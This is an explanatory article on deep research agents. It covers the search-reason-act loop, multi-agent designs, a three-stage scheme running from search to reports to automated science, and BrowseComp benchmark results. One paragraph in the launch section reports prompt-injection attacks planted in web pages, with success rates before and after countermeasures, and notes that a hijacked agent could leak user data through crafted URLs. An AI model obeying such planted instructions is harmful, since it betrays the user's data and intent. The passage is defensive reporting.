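# Deep research agents: the progression from web search to written reports to automated science

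## What a deep research agent is and how it works

A deep research agent is software that takes a question, spends minutes or longer searching the web and other collections of documents, and writes an answer with references. A large language model chooses what to look for and writes the answer. This model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and reason through problems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer deep research agents. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), traces a progression in what the agents do, from finding a fact, to writing a report, to forming and testing hypotheses.

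On its own, a language model can only produce text. It reaches the outside world through tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed format, such as a search query or a request to open a page. The surrounding software, called the harness, recognises each call, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The maximum size of that input is the context window, which is measured in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. A million tokens is equivalent to several thick books, but a long research run can still fill the window with web pages and PDFs.

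Before agents, the usual way to give a model documents was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software turns the user's question into a single search, fetches the best-matching passages from an index, and passes them to the model, which answers. This works well when the words of the question lead straight to the page with the answer. When the right search terms only become clear after some reading, RAG works badly because, as *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out, the model can use only the passages it receives and can't look for more.

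Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Tasks with one right answer can be graded with an answer key. Reports have no such key, so they are graded against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, often by an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Developers also use these grading methods to train agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes this kind of training on browsing tasks, some with known answers and some with rubrics, with a reasoning model as the grader.

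### The loop

At each step the model reads everything in its context window, writes some reasoning, and issues an action in the form of a tool call. The harness executes the call and appends the result, the observation. Then the model goes again. Written out, a run looks like this:

$$(q,\; r_1, a_1, o_1,\; r_2, a_2, o_2,\; \ldots,\; r_T,\; y)$$

Here $q$ is the question, each $r$ a stretch of reasoning, each $a$ an action, each $o$ an observation, and $y$ the final answer. The model generates $r_t$ and $a_t$ from everything before step $t$. Only the observations come from outside, so anything in $y$ that no observation supports comes from the model's training or is invented. The whole record is called the run's trajectory. A run stops when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on calls, time or tokens.

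OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) includes part of a real run. The question concerned the conference papers that the journal *Scientific Reports* published in 2012. One of them did not mention plasmons (collective oscillations of electrons), and the agent had to name the nano-compound which that paper studied. The log leaves out what the tools returned, so a reader has to infer the observations from the reasoning that follows them. Condensed, the run went roughly like this:

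| Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is from 2012, concerns a nano-compound and is not about plasmonics | Search for nanoparticle papers in the journal that year | A conference paper on plasmonic crystals |
| The journal seems to have a category for conference proceedings | Open the page | The page does not load properly |
| The site may be blocking the browser; a cached copy or an exact phrase might work | Search again | Four conference papers from 2012 |
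| Papers that mention "plasmonic" are out; the set seems to come from a materials research meeting | Search for the meeting, open the results | A page that probably lists the four papers |
| The remaining paper may concern graphene | Search for likely titles | (OpenAI cut the log here to protect the answer) |

A RAG system would have stopped after the first row. The agent found the meeting's name during its research and searched for it, and it continued when a page wouldn't load.

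According to the system card, logs like this show summaries of the model's chain of thought written by a second, smaller model, o3-mini, rather than the raw reasoning. Longer runs help, at least up to a point. When OpenAI raised the cap on tool calls in an internal set of expert-level tasks, the agent passed more of them.

### Four components, and how each one fails

Shi and colleagues divide the work inside the loop into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. Zhang and colleagues also list four stages, but they separate planning from the wording of queries and don't treat memory as its own stage. In many systems one model does all of this, so it's safer to think of the stages as jobs than as separate pieces of software.

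**Query planning** breaks a question into smaller ones. If someone asks how Norway, Chile and Japan each tax carbon, the agent can write three sub-questions at once and research them side by side. This is parallel planning, and it's quick. Other questions need sequential planning, in which each sub-question depends on the last answer. To find out where the architect of a city's tallest building studied, the agent has to identify the building, then the architect, and then search for the architect's education. Sequential planning is slower, and errors accumulate. If the agent picks the wrong building, the rest of its research will be about the wrong person, even if the sources it cites are accurate.

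Tree-based planning keeps several lines of enquiry open and can back out of a bad one. In RAG-Star, one of the systems that Shi and colleagues describe, the planner picks the most promising point in a tree of sub-questions and has the model add a new sub-question with a provisional answer. The planner then scores that answer against retrieved documents and passes the score back up the tree, where it influences the next choice. Such a planner is hard to train because it's difficult to tell which of many branches led to a good final answer.

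Plans of every type fail easily when the question is vague. Zhang and colleagues add that an invented step early in a plan can cause errors in every later step, and that developers rarely catch it because they mostly evaluate the final answer rather than the plan.

**Information acquisition** starts with the choice of search method. Lexical search matches words, while semantic search matches meaning by turning the query and the documents into lists of numbers and comparing them. Commercial web search adds recent content and very broad coverage. Any of these methods will miss numbers that appear only in a chart if it handles only text.

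An agent also needs to search at the right time. Some early systems searched after every reasoning step, which takes a lot of computation and brings in bad documents that can mislead the model. Later ones let the model search only when it lacks the knowledge, but this relies on the model recognising what it doesn't know. An overconfident model skips the search and answers from memory, and the studies that Shi and colleagues collect find that models are persistently overconfident.

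After retrieving documents, the agent filters them by ranking and condensing them and removing the code from web pages. Irrelevant but plausible passages easily mislead language models, so some filtering is worthwhile, but too much can remove the sentence that contains the answer.

An agent needs **memory management** because its context window is finite. It has to condense raw tool output, index it for later retrieval, correct it when better evidence arrives, and drop what no longer matters. Systems differ considerably in how much they discard. MemGPT moves the oldest messages out of the window into storage. MEM1 rewrites its notes after every interaction and discards everything else, which keeps memory use constant but makes any detail omitted from the notes unrecoverable. Zep keeps old facts but records when each stopped being true. An agent with weak memory can lose its plan halfway through,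 repeat searches, or mix outdated figures with current ones.

**Answer generation** has to turn the gathered material into coherent text. When sources disagree, the agent needs some basis for preferring one. Researchers have tried weighting sources by credibility, having several agents debate the evidence, and rewarding a model in training for statements that the evidence supports. The problem was only partly solved in early 2025, when OpenAI launched its agent and acknowledged that it could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

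Shi and colleagues cite a finding from a system called LongWriter that the longest coherent text a model can write grows in proportion to the average length of the examples used in its fine-tuning (the later training on worked examples). A model fine-tuned on short answers will therefore also tend to become incoherent in a long report, even when its sources are good.

### A lead agent and its sub-agents

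A single loop reads sources one after another and keeps them all in one context window. In June 2025 Anthropic described how the Research feature of its Claude models avoids this by using several agents. A lead agent analyses the question, makes a plan and starts several sub-agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context window. The sub-agents search at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then looks for gaps, starts more sub-agents if it finds any, and writes the report. Shi and colleagues put the number of agents at one or two for looking up a fact and ten or more for an analysis from many angles.

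A separate pass adds the citations after the report is written. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent with citation sub-agents as well as search sub-agents. The citation sub-agents go through the finished report and the collected documents and match claims to sources. This keeps a fiddly task out of the writing step, but it also means the citation pass can only look for support for claims that have already been written.

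The main reason to divide the work between a lead agent and sub-agents is the limited size of the context window. A sub-agent can read forty pages and return a paragraph, so the lead agent's window only has to hold that paragraph. The software developer Simon Willison, quoting Anthropic's post, noted that the lead agent also saves its plan outside the window at the start, because a run that exceeds 200,000 tokens loses text.

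Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The gains were largest on broad questions that split into independent parts, such as naming the board members of every company in a sector. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on its own tasks, and the two set-ups used different amounts of computation. In the passages that Willison quotes, Anthropic says multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may come from reading more. Multi-agent systems are less suited to tasks where each step depends on the one before, because little of the work can be divided among sub-agents. Early versions also sometimes started fifty sub-agents for a simple question.

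### From WebGPT to the first products

Separate projects developed the parts of a deep research agent. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) gave a language model a text-only browser and trained it to answer questions with references. ReAct (2022), from researchers at Princeton and Google, used prompting alone to get a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, which is essentially the loop described above. STORM (2024), from Stanford, researched a topic from several perspectives, drew up an outline, and wrote a long, cited article in the style of Wikipedia.

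Google released a research agent to ordinary users in December 2024, as Deep Research in its Gemini app. The agent writes queries, reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again until it has a satisfactory answer, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*.

OpenAI launched its own deep research on 2 February 2025, using a version of its o3 reasoning model optimised for browsing. A run took between 5 and 30 minutes. The agent could search, click, scroll, read PDFs, images and uploaded files, and cite particular sentences. It could also write and run Python, in a sandbox without internet access, to do calculations and plot graphs. The system card's examples are modest, such as working out what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. But computational experiments also require an agent to run code, and deep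 research could do this from the start.

At launch, the agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of over 3,000 expert-level questions. This was a strong result for the time. OpenAI's earlier o1 model scored 9.1%, though the agent had the help of browsing and Python. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the agent's pass rate correlated more closely with a task's estimated economic value than with the hours a person would need to complete it, so human time was a poor guide to how likely the agent was to succeed.

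Reading the open web also exposed the agent to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page for the model to obey. In OpenAI's tests before countermeasures, text attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4% of the time, and attacks that used images up to 18.5%. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5% for text and 2.6% for images. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set. It also barred the agent from constructing arbitrary web addresses, because a hijacked agent could send out a user's private data inside one. According to the system card, the model did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research.

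### The products in late 2026

The loop has not changed much since, but users now have more control over it. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT first proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can also confine the search to chosen websites, add files, and interrupt a run to change its focus or sources. The agent can read from connected apps, such as a document store, but cannot write to them. The finished report comes with a table of contents, a list of sources and a history of the run. The agent originally ran on o3, but OpenAI has changed the model more than once. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* covered one of these changes, and the product now defaults to OpenAI's latest models.

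Google sells developers two versions of its deep research agent. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presents one as the fast option and the other, Max, as the thorough one, for jobs such as preparing a due diligence report overnight. Both can run code, draw charts and search a company's private data, and developers can turn off web access. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, still listed both as previews in November 2026.

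Deep research agents are becoming harder to distinguish from general assistants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists researching a topic as one of several uses for ChatGPT's Work mode, alongside making spreadsheets and presentations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since 16 October 2026 the GPT-6 Pro model has been able to assign several agents to different parts of a task in an ordinary chat, where the user can open each finished part and see what the agent did.

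## The three stages and other ways of dividing the progress

In their survey, Shi and colleagues divide the progression into three stages. In the first, agentic search, an agent finds the right sources and takes a short answer from them. In the second, integrated reporting, it combines many sources into a long, cited report. In the third, automated science, it proposes hypotheses and tests them. Shi and colleagues call the last two stages "Integrated Research" and "Full-stack AI Scientist".

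The survey presents the stages as "a capability trajectory rather than a value hierarchy", where "trajectory" means a path, not the record of a run. A search agent isn't inferior because it does no science, since someone who wants to know a melting point has no use for a hypothesis. The survey's bolder claim is that the range of things agents can do reliably grows in a particular order, which could turn out to be false.

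### What each stage does

Agentic search suits questions that one or a few pages can answer. The agent filters the results lightly, does little synthesis and gives a concise answer with citations.

In integrated reporting, the agent combines evidence from sources that weren't written to fit together. It has to extract figures from web pages, tables and charts, notice where sources conflict, and say how uncertain its conclusion is. Typical products are market analyses, policy briefs and travel plans with many constraints.

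Automated science adds hypotheses, experiments and criticism of existing claims. The experiments include ablation studies, in which a researcher removes one part of a method to see whether it matters. Shi and colleagues also include reviewing papers in this stage, although a reviewer doesn't need to run experiments.

Their comparison of the stages with RAG, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| Feature | RAG | Agentic search | Integrated reporting | Automated science |
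|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Various other tools | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection to correct its own actions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory for the task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-form answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running code for experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Proposing hypotheses | No | No | No | Yes |
| Workflow | Fixed | Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |
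| Typical output | Short span of text | Short span of text | Report | Academic paper |

The biggest change in the table is the move from RAG to agentic search, the first stage, which adds tools, self-correction, memory and a flexible workflow. The next stage, integrated reporting, adds only long-form answers. On this account, the three stages share nearly all their capabilities and differ mainly in what the user wants from the agent and how the result can be judged.

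### The criteria

For agentic search, Shi and colleagues name four measures. Recall@k is the share of all the relevant documents that appear among the first $k$ search results:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|\text{relevant documents} \cap \text{top } k \text{ results}|}{|\text{relevant documents}|}$$

If four documents are relevant to a question and three of them are in the top ten results, recall@10 is 0.75. Exact match is a cruder measure, which is 1 if the answer is the same string as the answer key, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Citation correctness means that the cited page states the answer. Latency is the time between question and answer.

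Graders can't score a report by matching it to an answer key, so integrated reporting needs other measures. To measure fine-grained factuality, a grader splits the report into small claims, checks each one and calculates the share that are correct. A report with 200 claims might score 0.94 and still contain 12 errors. Verified citations extend the stage-one citation check to the whole report. A grader can count how many citations support their sentences and how many claims lack a citation they need. Structural coherence means the sections follow sensibly from one another and don't contradict each other. To measure coverage of key points, evaluators list in advance what a good report should contain and count how much of it appears. Without a coverage measure, an agent could get a perfect factuality score by writing very little.

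The criteria for automated science are harder to turn into numbers. Novelty means that the finding isn't already in the literature, and Shi and colleagues pair it with insightfulness. Argumentative coherence means that the conclusion follows from the evidence. Reproducibility means that someone else can get the same result from the cited sources or the code. Calibrated uncertainty has an exact definition, at least when the agent attaches a probability $p$ to each claim:

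$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

So about 80% of the claims that the agent holds with 80% confidence should turn out to be true.

None of the stage-three criteria requires the finding to be true. Calibration comes closest, but an agent that gives every idea a 5% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if 5% of them are right. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, lists validity and impact, which the stage-three criteria omit, alongside novelty, reliability and provenance. Validity seems the more serious omission.

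Reproducibility and novelty are also hard criteria to apply, because developers often don't publish what a reviewer would need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly in machine learning. The developers of 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to repeat a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking novelty.

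### One battery question at each stage

Suppose an engineer works on lithium-ion batteries with silicon in the negative electrode. Silicon holds a lot of lithium but swells as the battery charges, and these cells tend to lose capacity quickly.

The engineer first asks how much of its capacity a cell described in a particular paper kept after 200 charging cycles. The answer key records what the paper reports, which is 83%, so 83% is correct even if the laboratory's instrument was faulty. If the agent takes its number from the next row of the same table, its answer is wrong, however plausible it looks.

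Next, the engineer asks why such cells lose capacity. Swelling cracks the protective film on the silicon, and the new film that grows in the cracks uses up lithium. Silicon particles also break away and lose electrical contact. Researchers disagree about how much each process matters, partly because they test different cells at different temperatures, so two good reports could weigh the processes differently. But a report could also cite a real source for every sentence and still mislead, such as by comparing the 83% with a figure from a much hotter test as if only the material differed. Correctness is now a matter of degree, and it depends on what the agent leaves out as well as what it includes.

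Finally, the engineer asks for an additive to the battery's electrolyte that slows the loss. The agent proposes a compound, and a person or a robot builds cells with and without it and charges them hundreds of times. If the idea is new, this test is necessary because no web page contains the answer. Robots and AI already run battery-chemistry experiments around the clock, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

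Longer-lasting cells don't establish a discovery either. If the agent proposes fluoroethylene carbonate, the cells will probably last longer, but battery researchers have known about that additive for years. If the compound is new, the cells containing it might also have received drier solvent. Every repeat with the same solvent will then give the same improvement, and anyone can re-derive the result from the data. The finding would be new, well argued and reproducible, but it would wrongly attribute the improvement to the additive.

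A claim with no source is an error in a search answer or a report, but in automated science it may be the start of a discovery or a hallucination, which is a fabricated claim stated with confidence. Shi and colleagues treat distinguishing the two as an open problem. They separate generative novelty (new combinations or perspectives) from deductive novelty (conclusions that follow logically from known facts). They suggest giving an agent only documents from before a cutoff date, then checking whether later publications support its ideas. This test requires that the underlying model also have no training data from after the cutoff.

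### Whether the stages are cumulative

In Shi and colleagues' feature table, each of the three stages keeps every feature of the stage before it, but the first stage, agentic search, lacks the long-form answers that they credit to the earlier RAG. They also list RAG's typical output as a short span of text, which seems inconsistent with long-form answers. Perhaps they mean that RAG can write long answers but people mostly use it for short ones.

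The line between reports and science is less clear than the table suggests. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists code execution and data analytics among the ordinary tools of deep research agents, and OpenAI's agent could run Python from its launch. The table's row covers only code "for experiment", which excludes working out a percentage, but this distinction depends on the purpose of the code rather than the agent's abilities. An agent that can write a script to plot medal counts can also write one to simulate an ageing battery, although the simulation may be poor.

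A deeper difficulty is that a system can accumulate features without accumulating the matching skills. It may have a search engine and use it badly, yet run excellent experiments. It may not even need a search engine. Ding and colleagues describe FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes computer programs and separate software tests them, keeping the better ones. That loop can produce new results without any web search or written report. There is a stronger case that experiments depend on literature search in battery chemistry, where an agent that hasn't read the literature will keep proposing additives that others have already tried.

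### What "reliably" leaves open

Shi and colleagues describe the stages as an expansion of what systems can "reliably do", but they don't say how reliable is reliable enough. This matters more than it may seem. Let $s_i(t)$ be the success rate of the best agents on stage-$i$ tasks at time $t$, and let $\theta_i$ be the rate that counts as reliable. Agents reach stage $i$ at the time

$$t_i = \min\{\, t : s_i(t) \ge \theta_i \,\}$$

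and the proposed order is $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$. Without values for $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, almost any history can be made to fit.

If we require 95% of facts to be right but only one proposed additive in ten to work, automated science could well arrive first. These different thresholds are reasonable because a chemist would be delighted with one success in ten, while nobody would use a search agent that was right that rarely. If we require 95% everywhere, science comes last almost by definition, because human scientists don't meet that standard for their hypotheses either. The choice of tasks can also change the order, since an obscure fact can be harder to find than a simple experiment is to run.

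One remedy is to set the thresholds by human performance. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" takes a similar approach, tying its levels to human percentiles, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. For deep research, the thresholds could be the points at which agents match a competent librarian, analyst or chemist given the same task, time and budget. People would still disagree about a lot, but this would stop them from choosing the thresholds after seeing the results.

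It would also separate a first success from dependable performance. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a network of researchers, describes a "capability-reliability gap" between what systems can propose and what people can trust, and treats this gap as the main constraint on autonomous science. An agent that finds a single good additive has reached stage three once, but it may not do so reliably.

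### Rival schemes

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the research lifecycle, rather than the progress of the agents, into eight steps: idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, tables and figures, paper writing, peer review, rebuttal and revision, and dissemination. The steps don't always run in order, since a reviewer's objection can send a researcher back to do more experiments. Deep research agents do part of one step, the literature review.

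The two schemes place some tasks differently. Shi and colleagues sort tasks by the skill they need, so they group posters and slides with report generation in stage two. Kong and colleagues sort tasks by when a researcher does them, so they put posters and slides at the very end, after the research is finished.

Kong and colleagues find that agents do best on structured tasks whose output someone can check against an outside source, and worst on tasks that call for novelty or scientific judgement. They don't claim that agents master the eight steps in order. Idea generation comes first in their lifecycle, and they call it the least verifiable step in creating a piece of research. If they're right, a task's place in the research process is little help in predicting when agents will become good at it.

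*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides the research process into six steps: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. It maps more than 50 systems onto these steps and finds that most excel at only two or three. It also divides the field's history into three phases. In 2022 and 2023 developers built separate modules, mainly for preparing and running experiments. In 2024 they joined the steps into closed loops, and from 2025 they turned to scale, scientific impact and collaboration with people.

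Surveys disagree even about how to classify individual systems. Tie and colleagues cite DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web, as an example of experimental execution. But according to Huang and colleagues, its developers tested it on sets of factual questions such as HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which would make it a fairly pure case of agentic search.

*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), a survey published on 4 December 2026, links the stages of scientific work to levels of AI autonomy. The result is in effect a grid, with kinds of work along one side and degrees of independence along the other. A grid is useful because an agent may search the literature alone but need a person's approval before it runs an experiment, and the grid can record both.

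Reports from AI development suggest that it is useful to rate autonomy separately for each kind of task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes building an open model for mathematics and search, rates AI autonomy across one development workflow. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4 of 5, where AI plans and carries out work within human objectives. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never rose above 3, a difference that a single level for the whole project would have hidden. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, but gave only total shares, with no breakdown by kind of task.

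Different autonomy scales can rate the same system differently. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) has three levels and places two biomedical systems, Robin and Google's AI co-scientist, at the top level, where an agent can carry out the whole cycle of discovery independently. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that neither system has a fully automated way to run physical experiments. By the definitions of King's 0-to-5 scale, they look closer to level 2, which covers systems that need people to select, approve or pass on results.

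King wants the field to settle on one scale of autonomy and to report capability, reliability and scientific significance separately. King points out that a level 3 system could make an important discovery while a level 5 system produced trivial or incorrect work. Ding and colleagues' sample supports reporting these separately. They rated nine of their 24 systems as running a closed loop, in which results feed back into the next round of work. Seven of these loops were mechanical re-runs, and the only evidence for an eighth was its authors' claim. Only the ninth had outside validation, and it predated language-model agents.

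*Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) stays closer to Shi and colleagues, with a progression from search to review to research. It adds separate axes for the motive of the research and for its setting, which may be the internet, a simulation or a real experiment. In the battery example, testing an additive in a simulation and testing it in real cells both count as stage three, but they differ greatly in cost and in how much they prove.

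These schemes describe individual systems better than Shi and colleagues' three stages do, but they predict less about progress. A grid of tasks and autonomy levels is compatible with any pattern of progress, so no observation could refute it. The three stages are cruder, but they predict that progress follows a particular order, which observations could refute.

### What would count against the order

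The prediction can mean at least three things, and different evidence is relevant to each. As a claim about history, it means that agentic search appeared first, then reports, then science. Adam, a robot scientist that King helped to build, is a counterexample only if this order is supposed to hold for AI in general, because Adam didn't use a language model. By 2009 it had formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chosen experiments to distinguish between them, run the experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to revise its probabilities.

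Tie and colleagues' history covers only the era of language models, and it too puts experiments before literature review. Coscientist was already planning chemical reactions and controlling laboratory equipment in 2023, while they say literature synthesis matured in 2024. But the evidence for this order is weaker than it looks, because two of their main examples of early experimental work, DS-1000 and MLAgentBench, are benchmarks, and having a benchmark doesn't mean any system could pass it. Their history also begins in 2022, a year after WebGPT was answering questions with references from the web.

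The order of the stages can be read as a claim that agents need each stage to reach the next. Systems like FunSearch count against this claim in mathematics and programming. In chemistry or medicine, a fair test would be to take a system that does good experimental work, remove its ability to search and synthesise the literature, and see whether its findings get worse.

The most interesting version of the three-stage claim is about difficulty. It holds that, at any given time, agents are more reliable at finding facts than at writing reports, and more reliable at writing reports than at making discoveries. A rival explanation is that agents progress faster on work that is easier to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search with biomedicine in this respect. In the first two, a computer can check a candidate solution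 quickly, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative.

The two explanations often make the same predictions. For example, both predict that looking up a published measurement will be easier than finding a new drug, so slow progress on drugs doesn't favor either one. Their predictions differ for tasks that are scientifically ambitious but easy to check, such as proving a new theorem, and for tasks that are routine but hard to check, such as writing a policy brief. If agents prove new theorems dependably while their briefs still leave out important points or misstate sources, the order of difficulty is wrong, at least for mathematics. If their briefs become dependable first, that would be evidence for the order.

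## Tests with one right answer: how well agents find facts

Agentic search is the easiest of the three stages to measure, because a grader needs only an answer key. The best-known test is BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find on the web. The best score has since risen from about 50% to more than 90%. How well these scores measure agents' ability to find facts depends partly on how people wrote the questions, how much the search engine contributes, and how often agents come across the answers ready-made.

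### How BrowseComp works

Each question writer started with the answer, such as a person's name, and collected details that would identify it only in combination. Suppose the answer is a little-known bridge engineer who grew up in a small town, wrote a paper with a sibling, designed a footbridge that opened in the 1970s and once refereed a chess tournament. Many engineers fit any one of these clues, but perhaps only one fits all four. Finding the engineer from the clues may require looking into hundreds of people, but a few searches are enough to check a name once you have it.

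This makes grading easy, because a language model only has to compare the agent's answer with the key, ignoring differences in wording. (Developers now generate similar questions by machine to train agents.) However, the writer of a question knows that the answer fits the clues but can't be sure that no other answer does. If a second engineer also fits, an agent that finds that person gets no credit.

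People who tried the questions solved 29.2% of them within two hours. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, solved about 2% with browsing, and OpenAI's deep research agent solved 51.5%. If human performance on the same task is the threshold for reliable search, agents passed it on this test in April 2025.

Neither of the low scores is a natural baseline, though. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of deep research couldn't solve the questions. This screening pushed older models' scores towards zero, so some of the later rise came from how the questions were selected. The questions are also meant to be hard for people, who scored 29.2%. A competent librarian surely finds ordinary facts much more often than that.

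### The rise to more than 90%

Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page of collected results, lists 68.9% for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in November 2025. The figures for 2026 come from the developers, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A table in R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.

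| Date | System | One agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | about 2% | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5% | – |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – |

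Some of this progress came from using more computation on each question. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 use up to 10 million tokens per question, and the harness condensed the context each time it reached 50,000 tokens. Most questions needed far fewer than 10 million, but a higher limit helped substantially on the hardest ones. Better models also used tokens more effectively. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and a higher limit didn't help the older Sonnet 4.5 at all.

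Using a team of agents improves speed as well as accuracy. Ten copies of Opus 5 working together scored 3.1 points higher than the best single agent, and Anthropic estimates that they finished 5.9 times as fast as one agent with a 10-million-token budget, though they also cost more. The team's score comes from a pre-release configuration of the model, so it is a better guide to the advantage of using a team than to the released product's performance.

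Scores from different companies are only roughly comparable, despite the decimal places, because each company runs the test with its own harness, tools and settings. Ordinary subscribers, who have a much smaller budget per question, will probably get lower accuracy than the table shows.

BrowseComp is now close to saturation, the point at which scores are so near the top that a test no longer separates systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. That is about 14 questions. If we treat the 1,266 questions as a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of Astra's score is

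$$\sqrt{\frac{0.915 \times 0.085}{1266}} \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 points, so a lead of 14 questions could easily be luck. Yet the two models are far from equal. In the same set of results from OpenAI, Astra scored 64.6% on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench Science and Sol scored 22.4%. BrowseComp barely registers the difference.

Agents still can't find every fact, even though the benchmark is saturated. Astra answered about 1,158 of the 1,266 questions correctly. Some of the more than 100 it missed may be faulty, but it's hard to tell how many. When researchers later tried to assemble supporting documents for every question, they dropped 436, often because neither a model nor a human checker could put together the evidence. Even if Astra got all 830 remaining questions right, it must also have matched the answer key on at least 328 of the dropped ones. So most of the dropped questions seem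 to have answers that an agent can find, unless the model had seen the answers somewhere.

Saturation is also limited to the leading models. *CAFE* (2026), which describes a method for training search agents, tested a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. The model got 4.4% of the questions exactly right before this training and 7.7% afterwards.

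### How much of a score belongs to the search engine

An agent that searches the live web depends on a search engine its developers may not control and on pages that change from week to week, so a better score could come from a better model or a better index. To separate the two, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

The team first gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for replacements where the evidence was insufficient. This left 830 questions, with about six supporting documents each. To make the search difficult, the team also split each question into simpler ones, ran them through Google and added the results as distractors. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

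The agents searched it with one of two retrievers, the software that ranks documents for a query. BM25 is a classic lexical method that gives more weight to rare words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a semantic one. These are some of the results, with the average number of searches per question when the agent used the semantic retriever:

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches |
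|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

The better retriever added 21 points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with the better retriever. In this comparison the model mattered more than the retriever, though a strong model partly made up for a weak retriever, and vice versa. Still, the 14 points GPT-5 gained from changing only the retriever are more than the gap between many of the models that developers compare on BrowseComp.

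The stronger models' main advantage seems to be in searching rather than reading. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B got 83.3%, up from 10.4% with its own searches. These models could work out the answer from the right pages but usually didn't find them. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool.

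Repeated searching can partly make up for a weak retriever. Using each whole question as a single BM25 query retrieved only 1.2% of the supporting documents in the top five results. GPT-5, searching with the same retriever, found 61.7% of them over the course of its runs, because it could reword its queries and follow up on what it had read. Raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from low to high also increased its searches from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%.

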